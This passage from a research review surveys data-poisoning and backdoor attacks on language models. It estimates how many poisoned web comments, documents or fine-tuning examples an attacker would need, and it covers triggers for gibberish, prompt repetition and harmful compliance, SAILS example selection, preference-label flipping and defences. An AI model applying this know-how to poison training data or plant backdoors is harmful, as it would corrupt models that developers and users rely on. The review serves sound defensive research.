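Advertising also lets outsiders place content on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues used HALFLIFE to examine ads that automated exchanges place without the site owner choosing them. They found more than a million ad slots on about 330,000 pages in Common Crawl. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because these ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. The rest were images or items they could not classify, and none was a text ad.

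Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with one that did. This time, most of the ad slots filled, but about three-quarters of them held a frame from another website, and browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading what is inside. Only 5.6% contained text in the page itself, and none of that text came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of it was topic links that Google generates when it has no ad to show, and the rest was stray code.

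Such ads therefore have almost no chance of being included, so a low price per ad would not make the attack work. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or ads that a publisher sells and places itself. The researchers excluded these because the publisher controls what appears.

### What rewriting removes

After filtering web pages, some developers have a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose, then train on the rewritten text. To see what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed the filters, added four kinds of poison and had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested between 257 and 310 pages for each kind of poison.

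Poison that depends on an exact string of characters almost disappeared. Text that paired a trigger with random characters, to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of pages. Text that repeated the preceding instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. Ordinary claims survived much more often. A statement that one company's products are better than a rival's remained in 65.3% of pages, although it kept its question-and-answer form in only 34.3%.

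The fourth type combined a trigger with a harmful answer. The answer's content survived in 70% of pages and the trigger in only 6.7%. Most of the harmful answers in the rewritten pages would therefore have no trigger, so training on them might affect a model's behaviour but could not create that backdoor.

This affects the 250-page target because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor of the gibberish type. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need to post more than 500,000 comments to get 250 such pages through, even if gibberish passed the earlier filters as often as normal sentences do. For a false claim about a product, the number of comments needed would rise only from 6,300 to about 9,700. Developers who also train on the original pages would not have this protection.

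### What developers and site owners could do

Graf and colleagues suggest several countermeasures but did not test any of them. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, in which the software separates comments from the main text and either removes them or filters them more strictly. Removing every comment would close this route. If the software missed one comment in ten, an attacker would still have to post about ten times as many to get the same amount of text through. Comment-aware extraction would also discard useful discussion, and Graf and colleagues don't estimate how much that would harm a model.

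Provenance-aware filtering would take into account where text comes from, for example by giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. The paper describes these pages as a significant fraction of the web, but the 22.6% figure implies that they make up less than 1% of crawled pages. If so, a developer could drop them all with little loss, unless they turned out to be unusually valuable.

A third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages with new comments. Most new comments are harmless, so this would mainly show where to look more closely. It works only for pages the crawler has visited more than once.

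Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and look for repetitive comments. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments in the appendix's sample, so a change to its default settings could affect a large part of the web. But AI developers can't rely on these measures, because site owners decide how to run their sites.

### What a price would require

No one has measured what the comment attack would cost, and multiplying the number of attempts by a guessed price per comment would not give a reliable estimate. HALFLIFE starts with pages that are already in a crawl, whereas a real attacker has to post first and hope the crawler returns while the comment is still up. The Wikipedia study measured how long bad edits last, but the comment study has no equivalent figure for how quickly moderators remove comments. If half of the comments stayed up and the crawler returned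 to half of those pages, the attacker would need about 25,000 posts instead of 6,300. Both shares are made up for illustration, and the real ones could be much lower.

Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters, and AI companies may crawl different pages and filter them differently. If a company's quality classifier accepted 10% of the pages that reached it instead of 47%, an attacker would need about 30,000 posts instead of 6,300. A developer of a multilingual model wouldn't use the tests for English, which remove six in ten of the pages that reach them in Dolma 3. In languages with little text online, the same number of comments would also make up a larger share of the training data, though nobody has measured that effect.

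To estimate the attack's cost, researchers would need to know how much it costs to find suitable pages and to post comments that get past a site's checks, and how much preparation the attack requires. They would also need the share of comments that stay up and the share of pages that a crawler revisits. Some of this information is available without attacking anyone. Website operators have records of the spam they block and delete, and comparing successive public crawls would show how often the same pages reappear. For Wikipedia, the main missing figure is how many malicious edits an attacker could make before rate limits and bans stopped them.

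## Pretraining experiments: how much poisoned text changes a language model

Researchers estimate n, the number of poisoned documents an attack on pretraining needs, by training models from scratch. These experiments are expensive, so there are few of them, and the models are small by current standards. For one simple backdoor, which made models output gibberish, n stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. It is much less clear how many documents an attacker would need for a more useful effect, or how much of the effect would survive later training.

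### When researchers measured poison as a share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, studied what an attacker could do by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. (The lead author is not the Zhang of *Anti-AI in the Wild*.) They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, so 0.1% was 100 million tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, followed by direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

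The researchers tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three were backdoors, which are activated by a trigger. One was meant to make the model produce gibberish, another to make it repeat the text it had been given (which could expose a company's confidential instructions), and the third to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or state a false fact, for every user.

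The gibberish backdoor survived the chatbot training and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. The repetition backdoor and the product preferences also survived, but the backdoor for harmful requests did not. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, though their answers were no less safe than those of clean models.

Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares of poisoned text only for the gibberish backdoor. It worked clearly at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. Because every model had the same amount of training data, these results don't show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned text or the amount. On a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but only one million if the amount does.

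Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, and they used an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the whole dataset. The equivalent figure for Dolma 3 is about 0.004%.

### Seventy-two models with a fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and varied the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also had more data. If larger models learn more from each example, that could hide any dilution of the poison, so the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, from 6 billion to 260 billion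 tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which made 72 models.

The researchers used the gibberish backdoor again. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They scattered these documents at random through the training data.

They measured success with perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, then

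perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token in it had a probability of one in twenty. Random characters have a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

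Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its charts show that with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the other three by the end of training. With 500 documents, the rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four models. With 100, none of the models acquired a reliable backdoor.

An average over 300 passages doesn't show how many of them turned to gibberish. A rise of 240 could mean moderate damage to all of them or severe damage to some, so the average can't be compared directly with the attack success rates in other studies.

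### Why 250 documents worked and 100 did not

The backdoor appeared suddenly, once a model had seen enough poisoned documents. In Anthropic's charts, it appeared in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, in the 2-billion-parameter model after 100 to 200, and in the smallest model after 150 to 250. A run with only 100 poisoned documents ended before the backdoor could appear.

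The charts also provide the best evidence that clean data doesn't dilute the poison. The 600-million-parameter model changed after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, even though the longest run had four times as much clean data between poisoned documents as the shortest.

The researchers tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. The smallest number that worked was 250, so the true minimum may lie anywhere between 100 and 250. "Near-constant" is a fair description only with an exception for the smallest model, which changed last and least with 250 documents. With 500, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared.

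The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger dataset, the older yardstick, would take about 620 times as many tokens.

This result is consistent with that of Zhang and colleagues. Their backdoor worked with one million poisoned tokens but did not clearly work with 100,000, and 420,000 is between those amounts.

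The paper doesn't explain why its reported average length is higher than its method should produce. A document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text and 400 to 900 random tokens should average fewer than 800 tokens. The researchers may have counted with a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, since random fragments from one vocabulary tend to break into more pieces in another. If the shorter length is right, 250 documents contain about 200,000 tokens, which would make the poisoned share even smaller.

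### Testing another behaviour on a half-trained model

Souly and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the whole experiment for other behaviours, so they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies (checkpoints) from many points in training. Starting from a checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they continued pretraining on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They chose this behaviour because it changes what the model writes without making it incoherent and is easy to measure before any chatbot training.

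The researchers varied how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often a poisoned batch appeared. A batch is the group of examples the model processes before each update of its parameters. These settings covered poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Poisoned examples were less effective when more of them were packed into each batch, and the researchers suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

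In another test, they took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a 143,000-batch run and trained each on batches containing only poisoned text. All three learned the language switch after about four batches, regardless of how much clean data they had already been trained on. The poisoned model kept its general abilities, scoring within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests.

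These experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they don't support the figure of 250. A batch held 1,024 examples, so four poisoned batches contained about 4,100. Packing the poisoned examples so densely probably accounts for some of that number, but no pretraining run in the paper taught the model the language switch with only 250 examples.

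### Whether the backdoor lasts

After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more batches. The attack success rate started near 100% and declined slowly. In a run poisoned close to the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further reduction took much more clean data than the one before. The rate of decline also depended on how the poison had been arranged. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. The researchers drew no general rule because they had only three arrangements to compare.

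The poison in the 72 models was spread over the whole of training, so none of them finished with a long stretch of clean text. A developer who ended training with a large amount of carefully checked text might get a weaker backdoor.

The researchers then trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. But this was an easy test for the defender, because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A company that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose its training examples so well.

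The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Safety training directly opposes complying with harmful requests, and it removed the backdoor that made models comply. The backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a rare trigger survived, and safety training has little to do with that behaviour. If this is the reason, a planted behaviour that no developer thinks to train against would be the most likely to last. Neither study tested that idea directly, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

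### Why 250 documents do not corrupt any model

The experiments don't show that 250 documents can corrupt any model, although Graf and colleagues summarize the result as holding regardless of model or dataset size. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the only behaviour that 250 documents produced in pretraining was gibberish. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about stealing data, since learning to write gibberish after a trigger is far simpler than learning when and how to send confidential files to an outsider.

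Another gap is the ratio of data to parameters. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, and only for the two smaller models, while developers often use many more. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, which was 5% of a full training run for the models they copied. A full run would therefore take about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model. In a dataset that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.00002% of the tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed may well stay nearly constant there too, since quadrupling the clean data had so little effect on the smallest model, but that is an extrapolation.

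In all these experiments, the poisoned text was certain to be included in the training data. Anthropic argues that this limits the findings' usefulness to attackers, whose main difficulty was always getting their text included. It gives the example of an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the dataset and could simply make that page longer. The general point is sound, but Souly and colleagues' own results cast some doubt on the example, since poison was less effective when the model saw a lot of it at once.

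The companies that train the largest models could provide more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several poisoning rates, then check which ones still work in the finished model. This would test the pattern at full scale and with real post-training, without the expense of training a separate model.

Researchers have also started to study more harmful behaviour in small models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varies both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data, and follows the backdoor through three kinds of post-training. Its runs at the lower poisoning rates use one random seed each, so they can't show how much the outcome varies by chance. It reports success both for a single attempt and for 32 attempts,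 and the difference can be large. For instance, a backdoor that works 5% of the time would work at least once in 32 independent attempts about 81% of the time.

### General damage depends on the share

Backdoors are a special case because the poisoned text trains the model's response to an input that never appears in clean data. Clean documents don't undo that training, which may be why adding more of them makes so little difference. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to counteract what the model learns from the clean data.

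Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study this kind of damage. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both changed with the size of the model and the length of training, and the exponent a was not a whole number.

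That was unexpected because a fully trained model is at a minimum of its error, where a small change in its parameters hardly affects the error. If corrupting a share ε of the data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the error should grow with ε², so halving the poison would cut the added error to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that under such smooth conditions, the exponent is generally 2 and must be a whole number.

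They propose that the exception comes from rare, extreme examples that carry much of the useful information in the data. Suppose training limits the influence of any one example to a cutoff τ. A low cutoff loses some of what the rare examples teach, an error that shrinks as τ^(−β) when the cutoff rises. A high cutoff gives the poison more influence, which grows as ε × τ^γ. (The constants β and γ describe how quickly each effect changes.) The two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point, the parameters move by about ε^(β/(β+γ)), and because error grows with the square of the movement,

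a = 2β/(β+γ)

If β is 1 and γ is 3, for example, a is 0.5. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would then reduce the damage only to a tenth. Halder and colleagues confirmed the general idea in a simplified, exactly solvable statistical model. In that model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one choice of how extreme the rare examples are, it is 0.5 when data and parameters grow together and 1 when data is plentiful. Real language models have no explicit cutoff, but the paper hypothesizes that stopping training after a limited time has the same effect.

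The paper doesn't measure backdoors, and its poisoned shares are larger than those in the backdoor studies, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 250. But its results mean that the figure can't be extended to general damage. An attacker who wants to cause general damage has to plant more text as the dataset grows, and 420,000 tokens among 260 billion would probably have no noticeable effect.

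### Medical misinformation and the $5 bill

The low price estimate for writing poisoned text comes from a study by Alber, Yang and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (January 2025). According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, the researchers simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of them work, says that corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly.

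Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news item on a company blog, describes the vaccine part of the study. The researchers had ChatGPT write 2,000 false articles for $5. Models trained on data that included these articles produced almost 5% more harmful content. According to the researchers, similar attacks on even the largest models would cost less than $1,000.

The $5 covers only the writing, at a quarter of a cent per article, because the researchers put the articles into the dataset themselves. Graf and colleagues' figures imply that about one in 25 comments accepted by sites survives extraction and filtering. If articles survived at the same rate, an attacker would have to publish 50,000 to get 2,000 into the dataset. Writing that many separate articles would cost $125, and publishing them would almost certainly cost more.

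The $1,000 estimate seems to rest on the older assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. At a quarter of a cent each, $1,000 buys 400,000 articles, and an attacker would need that many only if the number required grows with the dataset. There is little reason to assume that the near-constant count also applies to medical misinformation. The false articles have no trigger and contradict the accurate medical text in the dataset, so clean data might well dilute them. If the near-constant count did apply, writing the articles would cost about $5 for a model of any size.

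The researchers also built a defence that checks medical phrases in the finished model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of links such as those between drugs and the diseases they treat. The technology site Hackster reports in *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* that this could catch about 90% of the harmful content. A company could use such a check without knowing what was in the training data, but it would need a reliable database of the relevant facts, which few subjects outside medicine have. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for other doctors, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

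### Changing which brand a model prefers

Graf and colleagues trained their own models to see what planted comments might do. They chose three pairs of competitors (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short questions and answers that favoured the first of each pair. They mixed these into web text from Dolma 3 and pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on examples of helpful and safe answers, using data that contained no poison.

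To measure the effect, the researchers took statements that were not in the training data, swapped the two names in each, and checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. A model without a bias toward either version would rate the attacker's version higher about half the time. The table gives the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% of tokens poisoned | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
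|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the comments clearly changed every model's preference. At the highest rate, the share of choices in the attacker's favour rose from just over half to nearly three-quarters.

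Instruction tuning removed most of the shift in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are about 1 to 3 points and don't grow even when the amount of poison increases a hundredfold. They may be partly noise, especially as the test used only 20 statements for each pair of competitors. When the researchers removed the labels that marked the planted text as a question and an answer, the shift in the largest model disappeared.

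Zhang and colleagues had found that product preferences survived chatbot training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different data for both pretraining and chatbot training, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the evidence that planted comments can influence the AI products people use is weak, at least for brand preferences. A company that builds on a pretrained model without instruction tuning has more reason to worry.

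The figures before tuning also allow a rough test, which Graf and colleagues don't make, of whether the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the 65-million-parameter model's data was about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's was about 280,000. These nearly equal amounts produced similar shifts, of 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model had eleven times as much clean data. At ten times the amount of poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The pattern is imperfect, since about 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11. The amount of poison still predicts the shift much better than its share does in this attack, which has no trigger. This is probably because ordinary web text seldom includes claims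 about which of two companies is better, so little of the clean data counteracts the planted claims.

### Whether 250 comments would be enough

Graf and colleagues assume an attacker would need 250 comments, which gives the estimate of about 6,300 posts on sites that accept them. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in 250 of those documents. Matching 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments and therefore about 210,000 posts.

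Which number is more accurate depends on what the model learns from. If it must be trained on a certain number of examples of the trigger followed by gibberish, their length may hardly matter, and 250 short comments could be enough. If it learns a little from every random token, each short comment has much less effect. Souly and colleagues did not vary the length of their documents, so their results fit either explanation.

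There is weak evidence that the length of poisoned examples matters. Zhang and colleagues' examples contained only 256 bytes of random text, according to their appendix, or at most about 300 tokens including the trigger and labels. At that length, their lowest poisoning rate implies more than 300 such examples in the training data, yet the backdoor had no clear effect. However, they tested their models after chatbot training, which may have removed the backdoor.

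Graf and colleagues' training runs don't settle the question either, because none of them used as few as 250 comments. The smallest run moved a 65-million-parameter model by 3 points, and it contained around 520 planted questions and answers if these were also about 50 tokens long. On the same assumption, the lowest rate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model corresponds to about 10,400 comments, and an attacker would have to make roughly 260,000 posts to get that many into the training data. That rate moved the model by 11 points, which fell to about 2 after instruction tuning.

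## Fine-tuning experiments: how many poisoned examples are needed

Most companies cannot afford to pretrain a large language model, so they adopt one trained by someone else and choose only the fine-tuning data. Much of that data can also come from outside the company. *Pick Your Poison* lists public instruction sets, crowd workers and conversations with users as routine sources. Souly and colleagues add external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but note that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of altering web pages. The experiments below measure how many poisoned examples an attack needs (n in the cost equation), but nobody has measured the price of placing them.

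A fine-tuning set may contain only a thousand examples, so 50 poisoned ones would make up 5% of it. A company that uses a small public dataset as published trains on everything in it, with no curation pipeline to discard most of the poisoned examples. An attacker who publishes the dataset controls every example, and adding 50 poisoned ones takes hardly more effort than adding one. However, a thousand examples are few enough for a person to read, unlike the contents of a web crawl.

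Wan and colleagues reported in 2023 that 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples could make a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative. According to Souly and colleagues, none of the earlier studies tested how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, and many reported only the share of data that was poisoned.

### Varying the clean data a hundredfold

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained the model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary questions and answers, poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. The refusals taught the model to keep refusing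 harmful requests when the trigger was absent. If the victim's data has no such refusals, an attacker might have to supply them too, which would double the number of examples to place.

The researchers tested each model on harmful requests that were not in the training data and had another model judge the answers. They used three measures:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of requests with the trigger that the model complied with.
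- **Clean accuracy:** the share of requests without the trigger that it refused.
- **Near-trigger accuracy:** the share it refused when the request contained a phrase that resembled the trigger but was not the same.

If near-trigger accuracy is low, the planted behaviour can appear by accident and give the attack away. Both accuracies stayed high in these experiments.

The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers fitted an equation to the results for Llama, in which N is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

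attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × N^(−0.86^b)

The table gives the rates that follow from it.

| Poisoned examples | In a dataset of 1,000 | In a dataset of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

According to the equation, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate in a dataset a hundred times larger. The equation is a rough summary. For instance, it can't give a success rate above 86%, although one model the researchers examined closely reached 96%. They also warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

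The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads examples and gets back a tuned model. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models, so the researchers could not tell why. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. They ran most of these settings two or three times, and some of those with the largest dataset only once.

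These counts are lower than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, but the two can't be compared directly because the behaviours, models and example lengths differ.

### Order and learning rate

The poisoned examples worked best when the researchers spread them evenly through the training data. Companies commonly shuffle their data before training, which spreads the poisoned examples this way without any effort by the attacker.

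When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed made them mostly ineffective. When they came last, about 100 worked nearly as well as when spread out, but smaller numbers failed. In one set of runs, 20 examples were enough at the start but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that ordinary fine-tuning puts the model in a state where the planted behaviour is harder to learn.

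The number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. In GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest. Lower rates also raised the number needed in Llama. Many developers reduce the learning rate gradually during training. In tests with this schedule, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect because the last updates were so small.

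The number of poisoned examples needed can vary severalfold with a company's training settings, but it hardly changes when the amount of clean data increases a hundredfold. An attacker who doesn't know the settings would have to plant extra examples to be confident that the attack will work.

### Choosing which examples to poison

Souly and colleagues drew their poisoned examples at random. *Pick Your Poison* measures how much an attacker gains by choosing them. It varies only which examples from a pool are poisoned, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, planted behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed. In three tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice.

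Finding the best set of poisoned examples is hard because the examples interact. In one test, a well-chosen set of four examples succeeded 76% of the time, while four copies of the best single example never succeeded. Scoring examples one by one therefore misses good combinations. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 10^21 ways to choose nine examples from 900, and each test requires fine-tuning a model.

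SAILS, the paper's method, first fine-tunes models on a few hundred random sets and measures how well each attack works. It then trains a small language model to predict an attack's success from the text of its set, uses that model to rank hundreds of thousands of untested sets, and fine-tunes on a few that rank highly. The new results improve the predictor for the next round.

The table compares this with random choice. Each small test used two to five poisoned examples and 100 to 200 clean ones.

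| Planted behaviour | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | SAILS, 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Giving a harmful command | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 67% |

The average success rate is 24% for a random set, 56% for the best of 1,500 sets, and 77% for SAILS. Trying many sets and keeping the best, without the predictor, therefore accounts for more than half of the gain over random choice.

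In larger tests, with five to nine poisoned examples and about 900 to 1,000 clean ones, SAILS reached 58% to 80%, compared with 20% to 34% for random sets. The random figures are again averages, while SAILS kept the best of about ten sets, so the comparison exaggerates the predictor's benefit.

The method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could access only through a fine-tuning service. Two selected examples among 202 made the model refuse ordinary requests after the trigger 72% of the time. The refusal rate averaged 16% for random pairs and reached 46% for the most effective of 200 random pairs.

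These counts of two to nine examples aren't directly comparable with the several dozen that Souly and colleagues needed. *Pick Your Poison* trained its Llama models on the same data 50 or 100 times, which gave each poisoned example many chances to take effect, while Souly and colleagues used each example once. The planted behaviours in *Pick Your Poison* were also simpler. Each was one fixed sentence or command, and an answer counted as a success if it contained those words, even if the model agreed to a harmful request without fulfilling it.

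The two studies also seem to disagree about clean data. When *Pick Your Poison* doubled the amount of clean data, the selected sets stopped working under full-batch training, where every update averages over the entire dataset. With small batches, the usual practice, the same sets succeeded up to 71% of the time in individual runs. Averaging over the entire dataset probably dilutes a handful of poisoned examples in a way that small batches don't. That would reconcile the result with that of Souly and colleagues, who trained Llama in batches of 32.

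### What selection costs

*Pick Your Poison* reports 76 GPU-hours for one small test, or almost exactly 1,500 fine-tuning runs at about three minutes each. For the larger tests, the researchers reused the predictor from the small ones and added about ten full-size runs of 40 minutes each, or less than seven hours.

The paper estimates that the cloud computing would cost roughly $75 to $150, excluding the attacker's labour, but cites no rental price. If the estimate refers to the 76 GPU-hours, it implies a price of $1 to $2 an hour. It may instead cover the paper's whole range of 500 to 3,000 runs, which would take 25 to 150 hours. It is therefore best read as the researchers' own rough figure.

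Whether selection is worth this expense depends on how much it costs to place an example. Suppose careful selection saves an attacker 40 examples. If each costs $1 to place, the attacker saves $40, which is less than the cost of the computing. At $10 each, the attacker saves $400. An attacker who publishes the whole dataset can add examples almost for free and would have little reason to select them, except to make the poison harder to notice.

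The attacker also needs a good substitute for the victim's system. A public dataset gives the attacker the clean data, but the company may mix it with private data or use a different model. In tests on nine other models, sets selected for Llama beat the best of ten random sets on six models for two of the behaviours, and on four for the third.

### Flipping preference labels

Some fine-tuning data records which of two answers a person prefers. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people tend to prefer, and then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* considers an attacker who works as an annotator and can change the labels but not the questions or answers. Cost in this paper means the number of labels changed.

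The paper shows that different sets of labels can produce the same reward model, so an attacker can look for the one that needs the fewest changes. The reason lies in how the reward model learns. It describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies them by a set of weights, r, to get a score. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers and θᵢ the share of annotators who prefer the first. Training adjusts the weights until

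Σ σ(r·dᵢ) dᵢ = Σ θᵢ dᵢ

where σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability. The labels appear only in the sum on the right. Any other labels with the same sum lead to the same weights, and the attacker chooses those closest to the honest ones.

This freedom exists only if there are more comparisons than features, because each feature adds a condition that the labels must satisfy. In the paper's tests on artificial data, the minimum cost fell below that of the original, naive attack once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

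On real data, the researchers started with an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. In a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method reduced the number of flips from about 8,000 to between 5,600 and 6,400, a drop of 20% to 30% depending on the model. In a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, the drop was 8% to 13%. In a dataset of 3,820, the method didn't reduce the number of flips, because the models had more features than there were comparisons to train on.

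The reduced attack needed fewer flips partly because it had a weaker effect. In the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, while the version with 30% fewer flips made them only 27% longer. The theory assumes that the attacker can shift labels by fractions and knows the reward model's features, but neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

The cost of flipping 6,000 labels depends on who does it. A dishonest annotator can flip labels at no extra expense while being paid to annotate, but may never see that many comparisons. An outsider might have to break into a company's systems to change even one label.

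### Some targets are much harder than others

In a targeted attack without a trigger, the attacker wants the model to get one particular input wrong. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, first posted in September 2025 and revised a year later, measures how much the attack's success depends on which input is chosen. Its main experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attack altered 1% of the 50,000 training images, with changes too small for a person to notice, and left their labels correct.

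The researchers took 100 test photographs of planes and tried to make the model put each one into each of the nine other categories, running each attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the 900 attacks succeeded in every run, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

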